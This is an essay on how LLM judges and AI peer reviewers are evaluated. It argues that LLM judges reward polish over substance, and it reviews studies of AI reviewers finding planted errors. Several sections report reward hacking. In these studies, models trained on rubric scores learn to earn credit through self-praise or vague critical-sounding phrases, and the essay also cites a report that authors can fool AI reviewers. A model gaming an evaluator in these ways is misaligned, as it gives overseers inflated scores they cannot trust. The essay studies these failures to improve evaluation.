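A larger experiment also found that an LLM judge responds weakly to changes in content. *Super Research* (2026) describes removing one to three key facts or insights from 120 reports, or adding one to three. The judge's score moved in the right direction only 15 to 22 percent of the time, compared with 57 to 80 percent for a graph-based metric. A score that moved at random would be right about half the time, so the judge's score probably often didn't move at all. That may be reasonable when a long report is missing a single fact, but it makes such a judge a poor measure of small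 improvements.

### Four versions of the same review

A full test also has to vary the polish. Suppose an evaluator has four versions of a review of the reminder studies. The thin versions list the studies, and the substantive ones compare them. Each comes as plain text and in a polished form, with headings, smooth transitions and a confident tone. An LLM judge gives these scores from 1 to 5, which are invented:

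| | Plain | Polished | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.3 |
| Substantive | 3.2 | 4.5 | +1.3 |
| Effect of substance | +0.4 | +0.4 | |

Polish adds 1.3 points and substance adds 0.4, so the metric mainly measures polish. The thin, polished review scores 0.9 points higher than the substantive, plain one, and anyone using the metric to choose between them would pick the wrong one.

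An evaluator who tested only polished versions, as in the DREAM experiment, would see the score fall from 4.5 to 4.1 when the substance is removed, also a drop of 9 percent. The evaluator would learn that the metric responds weakly to substance, but not that it responds three times as strongly to polish. The DREAM experiment didn't include plain versions, so Reasoning Quality may have the same problem.

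In this example, substance adds the same amount whether or not the text is polished. A real judge might instead notice a comparison, for instance, only when a heading labels it. An evaluator needs all four versions to discover that.

Comparing the metric's 1.3-point gain for polish with its 0.4-point gain for substance also requires knowing how much the evaluator changed the text in each case. A slight improvement in the analysis should move a score less than a complete rewrite of the prose. Experts can score the same four versions, and if their scores rise by 1.5 points for substance and 0.3 for polish, the metric overweights polish relative to substance. Polish may still deserve some credit, because a clearer review is more useful.

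*MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for testing LLM judges, applies both halves of the test to shorter items. It makes some edits that preserve an item's meaning and others that make the item worse. On a task with graded scores, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its judgement after about 6 percent of the harmless edits and moved it in the expected direction after about 65 percent of the harmful ones. It also changed its judgement about 3 percent of the time when the item was unchanged, so part of the 6 percent is noise. These results are much better than the invented ones above, but a judge that misses a third of the harmful edits will still overrate some weak texts.

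### Can expert examples teach a judge what matters?

When a metric mainly rewards polish, one possible remedy is to show the judge what experts value. Zhao and colleagues built LitJudge for this purpose, using the expert votes from LitReview Arena. It leaves the judge model itself unchanged and adds three groups of material to the prompt for each new pair of drafts:

- **Cases with a similar structure.** LitJudge reduces each draft to its headings and opening sentences, maps how the paragraphs connect, and retrieves up to three earlier comparisons with the most similar maps. These are meant to help with the question about structure.
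- **Cases on similar topics.** It retrieves up to three earlier comparisons on the closest topics, to show what experts regard as adequate coverage and support for claims.
- **Research gaps from human drafts.** It adds up to three gaps that experts wrote, choosing ones that are relevant to the topic but not too similar to each other.

Each earlier comparison includes both drafts and the experts' verdicts. The judge then answers the same five questions as the experts. The table shows how well the resulting rankings of ten entries (nine systems and the human drafts) correlate with the experts' rankings:

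| Question | Qwen3-235B, minimal prompt | Qwen3-235B, random examples | Qwen3-235B, LitJudge | GPT-5.4, minimal prompt | GPT-5.4, LitJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Claim support | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| Structure | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Research suggestions | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Overall usefulness | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

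With Qwen, LitJudge helped most on research suggestions and barely at all on coverage. With GPT-5.4, the largest gain was in claim support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.98 on overall usefulness, while Llama 4 Maverick improved only from 0.64 to 0.67.

Qwen's final correlation for overall usefulness is 0.78 in the abstract and 0.792 in the body. The difference is unimportant, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking of ten can change the correlation by 0.012. The body also calls these figures agreement accuracy, but the appendix labels them as rank correlations. The figures don't show how often LitJudge agrees with an expert about a single pair of drafts.

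Zhao and colleagues attribute the gains to using matched examples, not just any examples. Their control only partly supports this, because random examples account for about half of Qwen's gain in overall usefulness and three quarters of its gain in research suggestions. They ran no such control for the other judge models.

#### Does LitJudge recognise good reviews or familiar ones?

Qwen already ranked the nine systems much as the experts did, and its errors were mainly on the human drafts. Most of LitJudge's gain with Qwen therefore probably comes from ranking the human drafts higher, which might not require any better ability to recognize what makes a review good.

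Drafts by the same system tend to have a similar structure, so matching by structure will often retrieve earlier comparisons between the same two systems, along with the experts' verdicts. From these, the judge could learn that drafts with a certain structure usually win, without assessing their content. The research gaps taken from human drafts may also help it recognise other human drafts.

LitJudge did well on AI subfields that Zhao and colleagues had held back. In their biology pilot, it raised the correlation for overall usefulness from 0.59 to 0.88. But these tests covered new subjects with drafts from the same systems. A stricter test would remove every example that involves the two systems being compared. Running LitJudge on the four versions of a review would also show whether it responds to substance or to form.

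Relying on past expert verdicts can also put unusual reviews at a disadvantage. Suppose someone reviews the reminder studies by asking why patients miss appointments at all, and concludes that clinics should pay for transport instead of sending messages. If earlier reviews all compared types of reminder, LitJudge would have no similar case to show the judge, and the expert gaps would all concern reminders. The review might lose points even if it is the most useful one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can favour familiar forms and fashionable directions. They choose varied research gaps to reduce this risk, but all of those gaps come from existing expert drafts. They recommend LitJudge for development and for sorting drafts, not as a replacement for expert review.

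### Can critical-sounding phrases satisfy a rubric?

A rubric for substance is open to a different kind of polish, because a model can imitate the sound of critical analysis. Consider this invented sentence:

> These differences reflect a fundamental trade-off between scalability and contextual fit, rooted in each study's assumptions about patient behaviour.

It mentions a trade-off, a cause and some assumptions, all of which appear in DeepSurvey-Bench's description of good critical analysis. But it doesn't discuss transport, and it would fit almost any set of studies on patients. The benchmark's prompts require the judge to point to the sentences that justify its score, which should make empty phrases easier to catch. The prompts don't require the judge to check those sentences against the cited papers.

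The rubric for research gaps has a similar weakness. A survey earns a 5 if it identifies the major gaps in data, methods and other areas, and discusses each gap's potential impact. But a model can write persuasively about the impact of a gap that someone has already filled.

None of the studies here tests whether such phrases raise a literature review's score. The closest evidence comes from models trained to do well on rubrics in other fields. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. An LLM judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the training rewarded answers that met more of them.

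The judges sometimes gave credit that the answers hadn't earned. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected the judge's decision. In 21 percent, the answer was on the right general topic but didn't make the specific point. In another 17 percent, it made the main claim but left out the required reason, contrast or qualification, so an answer could earn credit for mentioning a trade-off without explaining it. A stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as a weak one.

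A stronger judge wasn't enough, because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to content, disclaimers or formatting an answer should include, and only 9 percent to being correct or avoiding something undesirable. The panel compared medical answers from the original model and the model trained with the stronger judge. It preferred the trained model on 86 percent of questions when it used the rubrics, but the original model on 78 percent when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. No human experts made this comparison, so the panel's verdicts without a rubric may have their own biases.

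An answer can also earn credit just by claiming to be good. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a search for answers that claimed to be correct or to meet the rubric. Their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when a judge regraded them with instructions not to reward such claims alone. These answers were already suspicious, so the drop would be smaller for typical ones.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score J as the sum of true quality r, bias B and random noise ε:

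J = r + B + ε

In the four-version example, most of the 1.3 points for polish would belong to B. The researchers planted a known bias by adding 0.5 to the score of any answer that contained self-praise, and trained a small model on the total. The total kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. On a health benchmark, the model scored 36 percent, compared with 43 before training and 47 after training without the bonus. In two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, however, the model never learned to exploit the planted bias.

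#### Do specific criteria help?

*RubricArmor* (2026) notes that an answer can meet the wording of a vague criterion without having the quality the criterion is meant to measure. DREAM gives an example. For a report on whether TikTok's owner must sell its American business, one of RACE's criteria is whether the report gives the deadline for the sale. DREAM's checklist requires the specific date, January 23, 2026. A report written from old information can meet RACE's criterion by giving an outdated deadline, but it would fail DREAM's.

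Ben Avraham and colleagues gave an agent 20 questions on current events and limited it to information from before January 2025, which was almost a year out of date. The reports' RACE score for comprehensiveness stayed at 50.0, but their score on DREAM's checklists fell from 79 to 45.

A substance rubric can be specific in the same way. It can require the review to name two studies, state how their results differ, and give evidence for an explanation of the difference, instead of rewarding "discussion of trade-offs". The invented sentence above would then receive no credit. The review's author should still choose the studies, since a fixed list of points would bring back the problem of grading every review against one answer key.

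### What does an evidence check cover?

Checking a review's claims against its sources makes it harder to score well with invented analysis. In DeepSurvey-Bench's check of 400 claims, pass rates were 91 to 94 percent. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark's scores reflect substance and not just style.

The check measured accuracy and citation but not insight. Each item was a factual claim and the papers cited for it, so a survey could score 94 percent without making any useful comparison.

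A claim also counted as correct if it was consistent with the cited paper, which may itself be wrong or out of date. For another DREAM experiment, Ben Avraham and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of true and false claims, each with a source that supported it. One false claim was that drivers must change their oil every 3,000 miles, although modern synthetic oils last 7,500 miles or more. A standard citation check gave a score of about 100 percent regardless of how many claims were false. A check that searched for independent evidence gave lower scores as the share of false claims rose.

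Contradiction transparency, one of the measures that Rasheed and colleagues propose, comes closer to measuring substance. It is the share of conflicts among the sources that a text reports openly. The comparing paragraph reports the conflict between Alder's and Brandt's results, while the list obscures it with a general statement about the potential of reminders. To use the measure, an evaluator must first find the conflicts. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate it with a worked example but don't test it on real reviews. It also doesn't assess whether a text explains a conflict, so an evaluator would still have to judge the quality of any explanation.

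### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator could combine these methods as follows:

1. **Score polish and substance separately.** Don't average them into one number. For each substance criterion, have the judge quote the passage that earns the credit. Withdraw the credit if the passage is missing or is only a heading, as in *OPD Before RL*.

2. **Try to cheat the rubric.** Ask a model for a review that meets every criterion but is otherwise poor, an approach that *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) applies to general questions. If it's easy to write a bad review that passes, make the criteria more specific. The warning signs in *PReMISE* (2026) are a useful guide to what such a review looks like. They include elaborate formatting around thin content and constant hedging that avoids any checkable claim.

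3. **Make four versions of each review.** Have someone who knows the field confirm that the polishing left the content alone and that the thin versions are accurate. Keep the lengths similar. Use more than ten topics. If the effect of substance varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, ten topics pin down the average only to within about 0.36 points, while forty pin it down to within 0.16.

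4. **Measure both effects.** Score every version several times to see how much the judge varies on an unchanged text. Repeat the test with a second judge model. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), overall agreement and correlations with people's preferences stayed stable across judge models, but agreement on the relevance of answers was 10 to 20 points higher with GPT models.

5. **Have experts score the same versions.** Each expert should see only one version of a given review, so that they can't guess what the evaluator changed. If the judge gives polish much more weight than the experts do, revise the metric and test it again on new topics.

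6. **Check the analysis as well as the facts.** Draw a sample of comparisons, explanations and research gaps. Read the studies behind each comparison, and search for work that has already filled each gap.

7. **Include texts the metric hasn't seen.** Test it on reviews by new systems and on good human reviews, ideally two on the same topic. Add some with an unusual structure or argument. If experts value these and the metric doesn't, it is probably rewarding familiarity.

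## When can automated assessment of research be trusted?

Most evidence on whether AI can assess new research comes from studies of peer review. Two studies from October 2026 seem to contradict each other. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI peer reviews were better than strong human ones on every measure they built. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, found that models recommended major revision or rejection for most of the published articles they reviewed, yet missed many errors that Hamroun had planted.

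Much of the conflict arises because the studies compared the reviews with different things. King and Worthington mainly had judges compare one review with another. Hamroun checked the reviews against facts about the manuscripts, namely that a leading journal had accepted them and that the altered versions contained a particular flaw.

### Did the AI reviews only read better?

King and Worthington took their human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment in detail on unpublished manuscripts. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 percent rated the quality of their review high or very high, so the human reviews in the comparison were unusually good.

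Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same 124 manuscripts. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared each AI review with the human one in both orders. It preferred the AI review in 132 of 134 pairs, and its choice changed with the order in the other two, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former journal editors, who judged the reviews blind, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases.

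For these verdicts GPT-5.5 saw only the two reviews, and the editors hadn't read the manuscripts either. A judge in that position can tell whether a criticism is clear and detailed, but not whether it is correct. King and Worthington therefore repeated the comparison with the manuscript included, and Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 pairs. Turner (2026) adds in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their lead when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, or rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, so length and familiar wording can't explain the result.

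The best evidence on substance is an audit that checked individual claims against the manuscripts. The AI's claims were judged wrong in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5 percent), compared with 152 of 956 for the human reviews (15.9 percent). But a claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, so a comment too vague to check never counted as an error. The audit also didn't count omissions. If Alder's reminder study had left out every patient without a mobile phone, a peer review that overlooked this but made ten accurate comments would have an error rate of zero.

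In the blog post *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) objects that nearly all the manuscripts were quantitative, that an LLM generated the criteria for comparing the reviews, and that the editors may not have been experts on the topics. The doubt about the editors matters most, because someone outside a field can't easily notice when a review misses an important flaw. Erz nonetheless considers LLMs excellent at reviewing papers.

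### What do planted errors reveal?

Hamroun collected 200 articles published in 2026 in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current models, two proprietary and two with open weights, reviewed each article. They recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of the 800 reviews, or 75.6 percent. The rate was 17.5 percent for the most lenient model and 100 percent for the harshest, which implies at least 85 percent for each of the other two.

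A model that recommends major changes to every article doesn't help an editor choose between them. The recommendation could still be right for any given article, because even articles in leading journals can have serious faults.

Planted flaws are a firmer standard. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) argues for testing AI reviewers with planted errors, which have an unambiguous answer, instead of measuring how closely they imitate human reviews. When Hamroun put one methodological or statistical flaw into each manuscript, the weakest model found 17.0 percent of them and the strongest found 60.5 percent.

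These figures show that models miss many flaws, but not that they miss more than people do. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. The flaws were different, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but even 17 percent may be better than a typical referee's rate.

Detection rates also depend on how hard the errors are to spot. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Models caught the initial errors so easily that the test was useless, and making errors that were hard enough to catch required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Deletions are probably harder to notice because the remaining text contains nothing wrong.

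The choice of model matters at least as much. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints from astrophysics and machine learning. Three frontier models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. Differences between models may also explain why the two October studies conflict. King and Worthington used one strong model at its highest reasoning setting, while Hamroun's four models varied widely.

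### One system tested both ways

If the standard of comparison explains the conflict, the same system should be able to please readers and still miss many planted errors. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, that found both results. Each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to its human reviews. The system ran on a frontier model, with credits donated by OpenAI. It examined each paper in five stages, drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

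In a survey, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the largest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). The AI reviews were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points) and making technical errors (0.22). Respondents knew which reviews came from AI, and the survey got only 2,009 responses about AI reviews, fewer than one for every eleven papers. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

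Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on papers from the previous year's conference, into which a language model had inserted 783 errors, one at a time. An LLM judge checked whether each review identified the error. The table compares the full system with a single prompt:

| Type of error | Errors found, single prompt | Errors found, full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
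| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The full system was much better than the single prompt but missed more than a third of the errors. In the survey, 49 percent of the reviewers and chairs agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. So an AI review can get good ratings from readers and still miss many errors.

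The two journal comparisons that King and Worthington cite roughly fit this explanation. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which were AI-written, and scored Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviewers on five of seven criteria. At *BMJ Open*, where the study compared the points raised in reviews of 119 articles, the human reviewers' points were more detailed and varied than ChatGPT's. But the studies also used different models and manuscripts, and two studies are too few to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the assessment method.

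Older models wrote thin criticism. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, found that GPT-4o mentioned 59 percent fewer scientific concepts than human reviewers when it listed a paper's weaknesses. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) counted a median of 36 separate concerns in GPT-5's reviews, compared with 11 in human ones. On ICLR submissions, GPT-5 covered about half of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, while one human reviewer covered about a quarter of those raised by the others. When each review was limited to the same number of weaknesses, GPT-5's coverage was only comparable to a human's.

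AI and human reviewers also score closer together when experts judge each comment separately. In the tests behind prometheus-eval's *CMU Paper Reviewer*, an AI reviewing tool, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6 percent of papers. That is a strong result, but far short of the AI's near-total win in King and Worthington's comparison.

### Correctness is easier to judge than importance

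The AAAI-26 system did worst on errors of significance, which concern a paper's contribution and its relation to earlier work. The stage designed for these errors found 82 of the 154, but only 69 appeared in the finished reviews. Poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact was also the most common complaint in the survey's written comments.

Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o referee papers from two finance meetings held in 2024, after the model's training data ended. Papers it scored one standard deviation higher were 44 percent more likely to appear in one of the top three finance journals within two years, after adjustment for the authors' reputations.

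All of this predictive power came from the model's scores for correctness and exposition. Its scores for originality and significance predicted nothing, and giving it a referee guide that stressed importance didn't help. The same pattern appeared with GPT-5 and with accounting papers. Lu and colleagues conclude that LLMs can check whether research is correct but not whether it is important. That may be slightly too strong, because if journals select more for correctness than for originality, even a perfect judge of originality would predict publication poorly.

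Exposition is a surface quality, so a model's scores may be useful partly because they reflect polish. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing no longer predicts success among LLM-assisted papers. If exposition also stops predicting success among these papers, the scores will become less informative as more authors use LLMs to write.

A model's absolute scores are even harder to interpret. Human reviewers gave the ICLR papers in Fichtl and colleagues' study an average of 4.3 out of 10, whereas GPT-5 gave them 6.8 and Llama 4 and Qwen3 gave them 7.9. Most of the models in Hamroun's study gave scores that were either accurate or too low. GPT-5 still ranked the ICLR papers in roughly the same order as the human reviewers, with a rank correlation of 0.60. The correlations for Llama 4 and Qwen3 were close to zero, and Llama 4 gave rejected papers slightly higher scores than accepted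 ones.

### AI safety research done and judged by models

The same difference between checking and judging appears in AI safety research. Some researchers want models to do part of this work.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data intended to largely preserve the models' general abilities. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

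Benchmarks already existed for all ten failures, so nobody had to judge whether a proposal sounded convincing. An agent can still raise a benchmark score without fixing the underlying problem. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the best methods on a benchmark they had held back, on conversations with several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over, so they are unlikely to have come merely from exploiting the original benchmarks.

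No such benchmark exists for deciding which safety project is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead measured how often models agree with experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher strongly preferred one proposal to the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77 percent of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time.

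Even the 60 percent may be partly luck. A judge with no skill would usually score between 40 and 60 percent on 92 pairs. If the 19 models' preferences were unrelated to the researchers' and to each other's, the best model would score about 60 percent on average. But Fable 5 probably has some skill, because it improved from 48 to 60 percent when it reasoned for longer, and it scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

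The other 18 pairs each contained two proposals for the same question. Fable 5's two scores imply that it agreed with the researchers on only about four of these. Baig and colleagues had told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models focused on it anyway. When the question was missing from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Relevance to a question is a surface quality, and the models rewarded it over research value.

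Doing well on other tasks doesn't seem to make a model good at assessing research. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

Agreeing with the researchers about the proposals wouldn't prove that a model can pick good projects, because nobody has carried the proposals out. In the studies by Si and colleagues, experts' opinions of research ideas changed considerably once they saw the results.

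### What happens when the score becomes a target?

A metric that mostly measures polish does more damage when a developer uses it to choose or train a system. Suppose a developer generates *n* drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. Let P be a draft's polish and S its substance, both in standard deviations from the average draft, and let the score be

J = aP + bS

If P and S are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the expected substance of the winning draft is

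E[S] = m(b + aρ) / √(a² + b² + 2abρ)

where m is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.5 for 100 drafts.

In the invented example with four versions of a review, the effects of polish and substance are a = 1.3 and b = 0.4. With these effects, if polish and substance are unrelated, the best-scoring of 100 drafts will on average be 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in polish but only 0.7 in substance. A perfect judge of substance choosing from only three drafts would, on average, pick one with more substance than that.

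Selection can also make substance worse. The formula gives a negative result when ρ is below −b/a, which is about −0.3 here. ρ could be that low if drafts have a fixed length, because each sentence of smooth summary leaves less room for comparison. With ρ = −0.5, the draft with the highest score of all 100 is about half a standard deviation below average in substance.

Training on a score can change the text more than selecting among drafts, because the model learns to write text unlike any of the original drafts. It will learn whatever raises the score most easily. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, for example, the medical answers improved when scored with the rubrics but got worse when the panel judged them without the rubrics. A developer who looked only at the training score would see steady progress.

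Peer review could put authors under the same pressure. Turner describes a proposal by King and Worthington that journals publish an official AI prompt and require authors to submit the resulting review with their paper. Authors could revise until the AI had little left to criticise. Many of those revisions would fix real errors, but others would only suit the model's preferences, a risk that respondents at AAAI-26 also raised. The proposal includes a second AI review with a private prompt, which works somewhat like a held-back benchmark. This second review would work better if it also used a different model, since changing the prompt doesn't remove a model's biases.

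Authors may also try to manipulate an AI reviewer, and *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports that this is not difficult.

### Which uses does the evidence support?

Automated assessment is most useful when it points to something a person can check. An author who receives a list of possible errors can look at each one and ignore the false alarms. Readers have no comparable way to find the mistakes in a ranking of papers by importance.

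Searching for errors is therefore a reasonable use of automated assessment, even though models miss many. Suppose that 10 of 100 manuscripts contain a serious error, and that a tool finds 60 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound manuscripts. It will flag 15 manuscripts, 6 of them correctly, and checking 15 is much less work than checking 100. Of the 85 it doesn't flag, 4 still contain a serious error, so a clean result cuts the risk from 10 percent to about 5, which helps but doesn't certify the paper. These rates are realistic for a good system. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* found that most systems had false-positive rates below 10 percent, with mathematics the main source of false alarms. Both rates vary widely, so an evaluator should measure them for the specific model and field.

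Models can also check citations if they have access to the cited papers. In the same audit, a specialised system called Skepthical was the best at finding citation errors in astrophysics. In machine learning, where the models' knowledge of the literature seems better, it did no better than the best single model. A tool that relies on the model's memory will probably miss more errors in less familiar fields.

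A tool can help check the coverage of a literature review by suggesting omitted papers for the author to read and consider including, but it can't show that nothing is missing. When Al Kalbani and colleagues had five tools search for literature on the Spanish plume, each found between 4 and 12 of the 18 articles that discuss it in substance. They advise researchers to judge the importance of each article themselves and to treat an AI-written synthesis as a list of claims to verify.

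Automated judges are reasonable tools for sorting drafts similar to those they have been tested on. LitReview Arena's judge ranked generated literature reviews much as experts did, but put human-written ones near the bottom. A developer could use such a judge to discard the weakest of 50 drafts from one system, then have an expert read the best few. An editor shouldn't use it to reject manuscripts unread, because it might reject a good paper with an unusual style.

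The evidence doesn't yet support using models to rank research contributions without expert checks, for example to decide which papers to publish or which projects to fund. Lu and colleagues would have the model do the technical check and people judge the contribution. TASTE suggests that one expert's quick opinion isn't enough either. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed with those of colleagues in the other pair only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68 percent for preferences held with strong confidence.
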